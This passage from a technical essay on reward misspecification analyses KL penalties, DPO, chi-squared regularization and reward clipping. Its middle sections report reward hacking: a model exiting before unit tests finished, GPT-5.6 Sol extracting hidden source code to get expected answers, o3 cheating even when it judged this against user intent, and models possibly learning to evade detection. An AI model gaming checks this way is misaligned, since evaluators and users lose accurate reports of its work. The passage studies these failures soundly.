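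Equal coefficients again produced unequal distances from the base policy. The KL divergence was 1.35 with the fixed reward model, 0.443 with the judge's labels and 0.096 with labels from test results. Each reward also had only one run. In the fourth run, the gold reward was again the training reward, so a program written to fit the tests would have counted as a success.

Trained models can exploit weaknesses in the way a checker runs. In March 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that a reasoning model in training had learned to make its program exit with a success code before all the unit tests had run. The training environment then recorded a pass. The weakness was in the software that ran the tests, so better test inputs would not have fixed it.

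An automatic score can also be free of noise and still have hardly any causal anchoring. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, using GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.02. The reward was a fixed formula that added up citations, legal jargon and length, and ignored whether the answer was correct.

After training, accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mostly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Among properly formatted answers, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 65.7%, but the trained model gave only about 35 of them. Average response length grew from 107 to 193 words.

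A limit on the optimizer contributed to this collapse. Responses could contain at most 256 tokens, but the formula rewarded extra length up to about 308 words, which would not fit. The model filled the available space, so the answer, which the prompt required at the end, was often cut off. The model may also have learned to avoid answering, since the formula did not reward committing to an answer. Rerunning the trained model with a higher token limit would help distinguish the two explanations, but Sahoo and Shenk leave that test to future work.

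## The same tasks, stronger models: when weak search passes for a sound target

Some limits on an optimizer, such as a KL penalty or a token cap, appear in the settings of a training run. An optimizer may also fail to use an exploit because it isn't capable enough to find it or carry it out, and no setting records that limit. This limit disappears when developers move to a stronger model, even if they leave the target and every setting unchanged.

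### Larger agents and the same rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately varied agents' capability in four ways. They built nine flawed targets across four simulated environments: highway traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each target and measured the true reward.

- Model size was the main comparison. The number of parameters grew by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the environment.
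- Training time varied in Riverraid.
- Action resolution varied in the traffic simulation, where the researchers rounded the car's acceleration to coarser or finer steps.
- Observation noise varied in the pandemic simulation. More random testing gave the agent a better picture of the infection rate.

Larger agents generally got higher scores from the target. The table shows what happened to the true reward as they grew.

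| Environment | Flaw in the target | Did true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | – |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | – |
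| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | – |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | – |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues call the sudden falls phase transitions. When the target was average speed, small policies merged onto the highway and slowed the other cars slightly. Policies above a certain size stopped on the ramp instead. Laidlaw and colleagues later tried to prevent this exploit with penalties.

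A developer who tested only small policies would have found nothing wrong with this target, because those policies earned a reasonable true reward. The target already scored a blocked ramp above a smooth merge, but no small policy blocked the ramp. It is unclear whether the small policies were unable to represent the exploit or training just didn't find it. The second explanation is at least plausible, since a command to brake needs few parameters.

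When the Riverraid target put too little weight on smooth movement, the true reward did not fall as the model grew. But when the researchers trained an agent for longer on a target with this flaw, the true reward rose and then fell. A test that varies only one kind of capability can therefore miss a flaw that would show up if another kind were varied.

Finer actions and better observations lowered the true reward while the target's score stayed about the same, so the drop could not be detected from the score. Finer actions also enlarge the set of possible policies, which alone can make a target hackable, as in the cleaning robot example from Skalse and colleagues.

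The glucose result depends on how one defines the true goal. Larger agents reduced the patient's health risk, which was the target, but used more insulin. The researchers had defined the true goal as low cost, and at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the extra insulin cost more than it saved. A doctor might well prefer the larger agents because they reduced the health risk.

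Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad policies without using the true reward. They measured how much each policy's actions differed from those of a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized one that had behaved acceptably. Each of their detectors performed near or below chance on at least one of five tasks.

### How a small gain in skill can change behaviour suddenly

True value can fall suddenly even when capability improves gradually. Suppose an agent can solve a task honestly in 4 steps, which gives a target score and a true value of 0.6 each, or exploit the target in 20 steps, which gives a score of 1 and a true value of 0. A mistake at any step reduces both the score and the true value to 0. If the agent gets each step right with probability s, the expected score is 0.6·s⁴ for the honest route and s²⁰ for the exploit. The agent takes the route with the higher expected score.

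| Reliability per step, s | Expected score, honest route | Expected score, exploit | Choice | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.394 | 0.122 | Honest | 0.394 |
| 0.96 | 0.510 | 0.442 | Honest | 0.510 |
| 0.97 | 0.531 | 0.544 | Exploit | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.576 | 0.818 | Exploit | 0 |

The true value rises with skill until reliability reaches about 0.969, where the agent switches to the exploit and the true value drops to zero. Extrapolating from weaker agents would have predicted further improvement. The target and the rule for choosing are the same in every row. The first two agents avoided the exploit only because they made too many mistakes for it to be worth attempting.

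Such a transition could arise in other ways, and Pan's team doesn't claim that this one explains theirs. But it shows why, when exploits take many steps or must be executed precisely, a target's good record with weaker agents is poor evidence that the target is sound.

### Cheating on METR's tasks

The nonprofit METR measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR estimates it by running the model on more than a hundred tasks and fitting a curve to its success rate.

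In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, and detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the same agent setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

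| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It regards any value above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the informative long tasks. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

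The jump from 11.3 to 270 hours also exaggerates how much the cheating achieved, because it comes partly from the fitted curve. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks. A logistic curve in the logarithm of task length through these points crosses 50% at about 13 hours. If counting cheats as successes raises the 16-hour figure to 75%, the curve is flatter and doesn't cross 50% until 256 hours, even though the longest tasks take only 16.

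The same choice mattered much less for earlier models. Reviewers confirmed cheating in 14 of 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR tested in November 2025.

| Model | Cheating as failure | Cheating as success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 3 h 50 min | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (second-hand figures) | about 5.7 h | about 13 h | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 11.3 h | over 270 h | at least 24 |

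The first row comes from an older version of the task suite. The figures for GPT-5.4 are less certain. They come from Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news article that relays them from an unnamed observer and wrongly describes the time horizon as how long a model can work on its own.

The target in these tests is the automatic score. METR had tried the tasks on people and AI agents to make cheating hard, and the scores for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max needed only a modest correction, partly because the model cheated in only about 4% of its runs. Anyone who had concluded that the scoring code was sound would have mistaken the models' lack of inclination or ability to cheat for a property of the code.

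Even with cheating counted as failure, the horizon rose from under 3 hours to more than 11. The stronger model was better at the intended work, whereas in Pan's traffic simulation the true result fell. But the stronger model's unadjusted score also overstated its ability by much more than the weaker model's did.

METR's comparison is weaker evidence about capability than Pan's, partly because the models differ in training as well as ability. METR also believes that the prompts and the wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats. Access to the scoring function matters too. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where it could see the whole scoring function.

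The models were also evaluated with METR's scoring code but not trained on it. METR thinks they learned to cheat during training on similar tasks, which fits OpenAI's report of a model that learned to exit before its unit tests had run. The cheating shows that METR's scoring code has exploitable gaps, but not how true reward would change as a model trained on that code.

The adjusted figure of 11.3 hours could be too high if the reviewers missed some cheating. It could also be too low, because runs that cheat count as failures even if Sol could have solved those tasks honestly.

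### What a fixed target must contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how many bits of information about the true goal a target must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it.

In a rough version of their simplest example, one outcome in a hundred is safe. The outcomes are split at random into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable. The designer has to choose the target without knowing which group that will be. The agent, which does know, brings about the attainable outcome that the target ranks highest.

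If the target contains no information about the true goal, this outcome is safe 1% of the time. To raise the proportion from p to V, the target needs at least

D(V, p) = V · log₂(V/p) + (1 − V) · log₂((1 − V)/(1 − p))

bits of information about the group in question. This is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, in bits instead of nats. Any group might be the attainable one, so the target needs this much for each of them on average. With L groups, the total is at least L · D(V, p).

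For V = 0.5 and p = 0.01, D is 2.33 bits, or 2.33 million bits for a million groups. Suppose an uninformed policy, one chosen without any information about the environment or the goal, is safe half the time. Then any target with less than 2.33 million bits makes the fully capable agent less safe than the uninformed policy. With a million bits, the agent reaches a safe outcome at most 28% of the time.

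An uninformed policy can be safer than an optimized one because most outcomes, including most of the terrible ones, take skill to bring about. Marklund and colleagues describe a humanoid robot controlled by a random neural network. It will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward function might rearrange the world to increase its reward.

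The general theorem replaces the number of groups with 1/a, where a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome, averaged over environments. The target then needs at least D(V, m + s/2)/a bits. V is the true value the designer wants to ensure, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximizes the best reward function that someone could choose without any information.

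This requires strong assumptions:

- The agent knows the environment and finds the policy with the highest expected score.
- The designer fixes the target in advance, and it judges outcomes, not the actions that led to them.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so knowing that one outcome is good says nothing about a similar one.
- The true rewards are independent of which outcomes, or mixtures of outcomes, the agent can bring about.

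Whether the required 2.33 million bits are prohibitive depends on where they come from. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 2.33 million comparisons, nearly eight times as many as in the largest dataset that Aouad and colleagues used. But 2.33 million bits is less than 300 kilobytes, which is tiny compared with the text developers use to train language models, and some of that text describes what people want.

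Marklund and colleagues expect far larger figures. For a coding agent, they suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that a safe target might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The terabytes seem doubtful, because the bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. If one in a hundred outcomes is safe, about 7 bits are enough to pick one out.

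They also relax the assumption that nothing carries over between outcomes. In this version, outcomes fall into clusters that share the same true reward, and a becomes the chance of reaching the most attainable cluster. They argue that clustering needn't help, because similar outcomes may all be attainable or all out of reach. The result depends heavily on how strongly attainability is correlated within a cluster. If a cluster has a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, at least one of them is attainable 63% of the time. The multiplier 1/a then falls from a million to about 1.6. Real outcomes probably fall somewhere between full correlation and independence, and the theorem doesn't determine where.

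### A limit that makes a poor target useful

Marklund's team also proves a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. If the designer can supply any nonzero number of bits, however small, there is some target and some limit on the optimizer with which the agent does better than the best uninformed policy. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value, so there is something to gain by choosing among them.

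In this theorem, a KL penalty limits the agent by keeping it near an even mix of the best uninformed policies. The model is no smaller, and the agent still has perfect information about the environment. The solution is again exponential tilting, with an optimization pressure b in place of 1/λ.

When the pressure b is zero, the rate at which average true value changes with b equals the covariance between the target's score and the true value across the policies in the mix. If that covariance is positive on average, a small enough amount of pressure raises average true value, even if the target ranks some terrible outcome highest.

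A target that succeeds under the penalty may therefore still contain too little information for an unlimited agent. The theorem gives no method for choosing b, and the gain may be tiny. Marklund and colleagues suggest that KL penalties and early stopping both restrict what the agent learns about its environment. By analogy, a less capable model would presumably learn less too, but the theorem doesn't cover agents limited by weak search.

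### Does a more capable model understand the goal better?

However, a stronger model may also have a better grasp of what its developers want, which might make it less likely to exploit a flawed target. Some evidence supports this, or at least does not contradict it. In the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, a larger policy did not overoptimize sooner, though they compared only two sizes.

Pan and colleagues found a case where capability clearly helped. In one version of Riverraid, the target rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true goal was the game's ordinary score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints. They didn't need to understand the goal to do this, because surviving happened to take the plane through the checkpoints, so the credit belongs to the target's causal anchoring. Some agents still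 exploited a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level.

METR's findings on o3 test the reply more directly. After o3 had planned to cheat on one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, it consistently judged that its cheating was what the user wanted. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with real research, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

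So models sometimes cheat even when they understand the goal. Understanding helps only if training has also taught the model to act on it, and training that rewards only the score doesn't do that. METR thinks that more training in following people's intentions, across more varied environments, might be enough to stop the cheating. METR's human testers understood the tasks and had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models do. People did, however, have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

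According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor, although the absolute rate was low. OpenAI attributed this partly to the model's eagerness to finish the task and partly to its reading instructions too permissively. A better understanding of users' intentions could reduce the permissive reading, but not necessarily the eagerness.

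If detected cheating falls sharply in a later model, the model may be pursuing the intended goal or may have learned to avoid detection. METR says it could become more worried after such a drop because of the second possibility. Telling the two apart would take access to the developer's internal systems.

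## When the KL penalty is counted as part of the target

So far, the KL penalty has counted as a limit on the optimizer. One could object that this is only a choice of label, since the penalty and the target's score appear in the same formula. A developer could count the penalty as part of the target, and it would then be correct to credit the target with the penalty's effect.

The algebra supports this objection. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the policy's own answers, so

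Σ π(x) · s(x) − λ · D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) · [ s(x) − λ · ln( π(x)/π₀(x) ) ].

The right-hand side is the average of a new reward, with no separate penalty. The new reward lowers the score of answers the policy gives more often than the base policy does, and raises the score of answers it gives less often. RLHF software usually implements the penalty this way, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

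The new reward is an unusual target, though, because it changes whenever the policy changes. In the three-answer example, with target A and a coefficient of 1/10, it starts equal to A's scores of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Once training reaches the best policy, all three answers score 0.575. These final scores would be useless as a fixed target elsewhere, since every policy would average 0.575, even one that always gives the worst answer. The restraint comes from recomputing the scores during training, which requires the base policy and the coefficient as well as A.

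### Matching a fixed distribution

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, avoid this problem by describing the target as a distribution. They start from the tilted optimum, π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(s(x)/λ) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives s(x) = λ · ln(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + λ · ln Z. When we substitute this into the penalized score, the terms with π₀ cancel and leave

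λ · ln Z − λ · D(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so maximizing the penalized score is the same as minimizing the distance to π*, which stays fixed throughout training. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a similar proof. In Bayesian terms, the base policy is the prior, exp(s(x)/λ) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior.

Korbak's team also argues that this distribution is closer to what developers want. Without the KL penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring text, which would make it a poor language model even if the score captured people's preferences perfectly. On this view, preserving the base model's variety is part of the goal.

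The team then separates modelling, which defines the desired distribution, from inference, which approximates it. Either can fail without the other. The division is useful, but it puts the KL coefficient under modelling and early stopping under inference, even though penalized and early-stopped policies had the same gold reward at the same distance from the base policy in OpenAI's 2022 experiment. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which adopts the Bayesian reading, also mentions this finding.

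The Bayesian description also does not identify the cause of a failure. With target A and a coefficient of 1/300, the policy in the example matches π* exactly and has a true value of 0.429, so the fault must lie in the modelling. But the modelling combines A's scores, the base policy and the coefficient, and the same scores and base policy gave a true value of 0.824 when the coefficient was 1/10.

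Korbak and colleagues attribute the success of RLHF to its KL term, not to reward maximization. They argue that reinforcement learning degenerates without that term, while related methods that only minimize a divergence work well. Those methods still need a score or a rule to define the desired distribution, so the comparison supports a claim about the form of the objective but not about the accuracy of any particular score.

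### The penalty as an adversary

Another result makes the penalty look like caution built into the target. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then changes the rewards. In the simplest case, the adversary lowers the score of each answer by Δ(x), or raises it if Δ(x) is negative, subject to

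Σ π₀(x) · exp( Δ(x)/λ ) ≤ 1.

The adversary lowers the policy's average score the most by choosing Δ(x) = λ · ln(π(x)/π₀(x)), which reduces it to the penalized score. This choice meets the condition exactly, because the sum becomes Σ π(x), which is 1. The policy that maximizes the penalized score therefore has the highest worst-case score against this adversary. If the true reward is one the adversary could have chosen, the policy's true reward is at least its penalized score.

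The condition lets the adversary lower a single answer's score by at most λ · ln(1/π₀(x)), so the limit is larger for rarer answers. With λ = 1/10, the limit is 0.39 for the worst answer in the three-answer example, which the base policy gives 2% of the time, and 0.07 for each of the others. In this sense, the KL penalty works like a target that scores rare answers more conservatively.

But the caution contains no information about where the target is wrong, because the condition involves only the base policy and the coefficient. An ensemble's disagreement penalty at least uses the reward models' scores. If a different base policy gave each of the three answers equally often, the largest possible cut for the worst answer would shrink from 0.39 to 0.11, even though A would overrate that answer just as much.

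The guarantee also allows the true value to fall below the base policy's. A's errors meet the condition at every coefficient above about 1/16, so the guarantee applies at 1/10. There it ensures a true value of at least 0.575, but the base policy already had 0.743. A's errors meet the condition only because A's scores for the base policy's answers are 0.19 too low on average. Errors that average zero under the base policy meet the condition only if they are all zero.

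How the penalty is written can even reverse a conclusion about robustness. Some developers reward a policy for being random, while others penalize its KL divergence from a policy that chooses every action with equal probability. The two objectives differ only by a constant, so they have the same best policy. Brekelmans and colleagues note that an earlier analysis of the first version suggested that stronger regularization may hurt robustness. They find the opposite when they analyze the second version.

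### One coefficient for the target and the limit

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the same equation as before, s(x) = λ · ln(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + λ · ln Z, where Z can differ between prompts but is the same for all answers to one prompt.

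DPO then assumes, as most reward models do, that people prefer answer x to answer y with probability

1 / ( 1 + exp( s(y) − s(x) ) ).

Only the difference between the scores matters, so λ · ln Z cancels and the probability depends only on the policy, the base policy and λ. DPO adjusts the policy to make the observed choices as likely as possible. The trained policy thus contains an implicit reward, λ · ln(π(x)/π₀(x)), which is defined up to a term that depends only on the prompt. (The DPO literature writes β for λ.)

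Suppose the base policy gives two answers equally often and people prefer the first 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1. The fitted policy gives the first answer 73% of the time with λ = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time with λ = 1/10. Both policies fit the comparisons equally well and have the same implicit reward, but the second is much further from the base policy.

Nobody can work out a policy's implicit reward without knowing the KL coefficient λ. If a policy gives the first of two answers 90% of the time and λ = 1, the score difference is 2.2, so people would be expected to prefer the first answer 90% of the time. If λ = 1/10, the same policy implies a difference of 0.22, and the expected preference is 55%.

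When the fit is perfect, λ changes the policy but not the implicit target. Real training is imperfect, so λ can affect both. DPO training starts from the base policy, so the implicit reward is initially zero for every answer. Stopping a DPO run early therefore changes the implicit target as well as the policy's distance from the base policy, whereas stopping an ordinary RLHF run early does not change the reward model.

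### Is anything left to overoptimize?

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that DPO did better than PPO in its tests. It explains that DPO avoids reward overoptimization because it doesn't use a reward model during training. The paper acknowledges that other researchers have reported overoptimization with DPO, but treats that as overfitting to the training data.

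In 2024 experiments, Rafailov and colleagues tested whether performance declines anyway. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven KL coefficients.

With all three methods, the win rate against reference summaries, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves about as well as a quadratic in d, and with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Under loose penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse as they moved further from the base policy. The decline began before they had seen the whole dataset once, so repeated training on the same comparisons can't explain it.

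The smallest model moved furthest at the same coefficients and began to decline almost immediately. The largest declined less, and hardly at all with IPO. This comparison can't separate the effects of the target from those of the optimizer, because in DPO one network is both the reward model and the policy, and a larger network changes both. In OpenAI's experiment, researchers could enlarge the reward model while keeping the policy fixed.

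DPO is known to often make answers longer without making them better, so the team also added a term that discourages length. This shifted the curve of win rate against KL divergence, and over part of the range the length-corrected model did worse than the ordinary one. The win rate still rose and then fell, and the correction may have made the decline worse. Since the team compared the models over a range of KL divergences, the result is fairly good evidence that length was not the target's only flaw.

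Length also predicted the implicit reward better in smaller models and under tighter KL budgets. The KL coefficient therefore seems to have changed what the implicit target favoured, as well as how far the policy moved. The team suspects that models with little capacity or a tight KL budget rely more on simple features such as length.

The paper explains the decline using a prompt with three possible answers. The data contain two comparisons between the first two answers, and each answer wins once. If the base policy gives those two answers equally often, any policy that also gives them equally often minimizes DPO's loss, however much probability it puts on the third answer, which nobody has judged. If the third answer's probability rises from 0.1% to 99.9%, the policy moves 6.9 nats in KL divergence, but the loss does not change, whatever the KL coefficient.

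In ordinary RLHF, the KL penalty would discourage the policy from shifting probability to answers outside the dataset, because training computes the penalty on the policy's own answers. DPO compares probabilities only for answers in the dataset, so its coefficient doesn't reliably limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. The probabilities of other answers depend on how the network generalizes. In a small simulated environment with a single comparison, all three methods tested shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

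DPO has no fixed score for the policy to exploit, but the true reward can still fall as training continues. A follow-up, *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), describes rising and falling curves as common among methods like DPO. Its method adjusts the KL penalty during training, and its best result beat ordinary DPO's on one set of preference data.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reweights the training data and reports no overoptimization even with weak regularization. But its policies stayed much closer to the base policy than those trained with other methods, so they may never have reached the distance at which the others declined. The method also caps the weights, and raising the cap increased both the KL divergence and the win rate. This suggests that the tighter caps had stopped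 the policy while its win rate was still rising.

### Replacing KL with chi-squared

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) partly blame the KL penalty itself. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), changes one line of DPO by replacing ln z with z + ln z, where z is the ratio π(x)/π₀(x). The implicit reward becomes λ · (z + ln z), which amounts to penalizing the chi-squared divergence as well as the KL divergence.

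The extra term penalizes large changes much more heavily. If all scores lie within a range of R, a KL penalty alone, with coefficient λ, allows an answer to become up to exp(R/λ) times as likely as before. With both penalties, the limit is 1 + R/λ. If R is 1 and λ is 1/10, the limit is about 22,000 with the KL penalty alone and 11 with both.

χPO's guarantee depends on how well the comparisons cover the policy one hopes to match. For a policy π, the measure of coverage is

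C = Σ π(x)² / π₀(x),

where smaller values mean better coverage. In the three-answer example, C is about 2 for always giving the best answer and 50 for always giving the worst. The number of comparisons that χPO needs to do nearly as well as π grows in proportion to C for that policy alone. For DPO, the corresponding number depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent. As in the correlation bound, the chi-squared divergence limits how far a target's accuracy under the base policy carries over to another policy.

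If good answers are very rare under the base policy, χPO's guarantee is weak. It also assumes that the model can represent the best penalized policy, that the implicit rewards are bounded, and that people's choices follow the probability formula above. The best coefficient depends on C, which developers don't know in advance.

In one of the paper's examples, both methods use the same wrong reward. The base policy gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. In the version considered here, it gives each of two rare answers 5% of the time, and one is worth 1 and the other 0. All remaining answers are worth 0. The comparisons happen to include neither rare answer, so the fitted reward may swap their values.

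| Penalty | Coefficient | KL divergence (nats) | Probability of the overrated answer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (base policy) | – | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| KL | 0.10 | 2.61 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| KL and chi-squared | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| KL | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

At equal coefficients, the true rewards differ by 0.33, but the policies have moved very different distances from the base policy. At an equal KL divergence of 0.63 nats, the difference is 0.07. Most of χPO's advantage at equal coefficients therefore comes from staying closer to the base policy. The rest comes from the shape of the penalty, since the fitted reward and the distance are the same in the second comparison.

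The team's experiment leaves a similar question open. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the Reddit summarization data with both methods and used GPT-4o to judge the results. The table shows win rates averaged over three runs.

| Coefficient | Passes through the data | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
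| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

χPO clearly tolerates long training and low coefficients better than DPO does. But at equal coefficients it also stayed much closer to the base policy, so the table doesn't reveal how much of the benefit comes from the shape of the penalty. At each method's best setting, the difference is within the margin of error. χPO's win rate also dropped to 48.0% after four passes at the higher coefficient, so its guarantee doesn't rule out a decline during long training.

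*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) also finds that KL regularization is worse than chi-squared in the worst case, but that the two differ little when the model can't move far from the base policy. A comparison under that limit might therefore find no difference between them.

### What a claim about the target has to hold fixed

A lemma in the paper by Huang and colleagues shows how easily we can move the line between target and optimizer. Any policy that gives every answer a nonzero probability is the best policy, under a KL penalty, for the reward λ · ln(π(x)/π₀(x)). This holds both for a policy whose training stopped early and for one that has collapsed. If we define the target as whatever the policy maximizes, no policy overoptimizes, and the idea of Goodhart resistance loses its meaning.

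A developer can count the KL penalty as part of the target, as long as any claim about that target covers the scores, the base policy and the coefficient together. In the three-answer example, A's scores with the original base policy and a coefficient of 1/10 raise the true value from 0.743 to 0.824. If the base policy gives each answer equally often, the same scores and coefficient lower it from 0.633 to 0.623.

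The first result applies only to that combination and doesn't carry over to the second. This matters because reward models can be reused after the training run they were built for. Another developer who reuses A gets only its scores, and may apply them to a new base policy, change the KL coefficient, or use them to choose among drafts. To support a claim about the scores themselves, an experiment has to vary the scores while keeping the base policy, the distance from it and the kind of optimizer the same.

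### Reward clipping

Reward clipping replaces every score above a cap with the cap. It looks like a change to the target because it changes the scores. It also limits the optimizer, because answers that would have scored above the cap no longer earn extra reward.

In the three-answer example, clipping A's scores at 0.62 gives the best and worst answers the same score. As the KL coefficient approaches zero, the policy drops the middle answer and keeps the other two in their original proportions, 49 to 2. The true value rises to 0.880 without ever falling. A quantilizer that picks from the top 51% of the base policy's answers, ranked by the unclipped scores, produces the same policy. A developer could therefore credit the 0.880 to a better target or to a limit on the optimizer.

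The two descriptions stop being equivalent when something else changes.

| Situation | True value with scores clipped at 0.62 | True value with a quantilizer at 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.880 | 0.880 |
| The base policy gives each answer equally often | 0.650 | 0.573 |
| Someone doubles all of A's scores | 0.743 | 0.880 |

In the last row, all the doubled scores are above the cap, so the clipped scores are equal and the policy stays at its starting point. The quantilizer uses only the ranking, so doubling the scores doesn't affect it.

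The clipped score and the quantilizer also differ when the KL penalty is removed altogether. Without the penalty, a policy that always gives the worst answer ties with one that always gives the best answer for the highest possible clipped score, so training could end at either. With the original base policy, the quantilizer can give the worst answer at most about 4% of the time.

In χPO, the two descriptions are harder to separate. The method clips differences between implicit rewards, which the paper presents as a way to keep those rewards within a known range. But the implicit reward is a function of π(x)/π₀(x), so bounding it also limits how much more likely any answer can become. Developers can still find out what the clipping contributes by training with and without it on the same comparisons and base policy, then comparing the resulting policies at the same distance from that base.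 If the advantage disappears, the clipping worked only by keeping the policy closer to the base.
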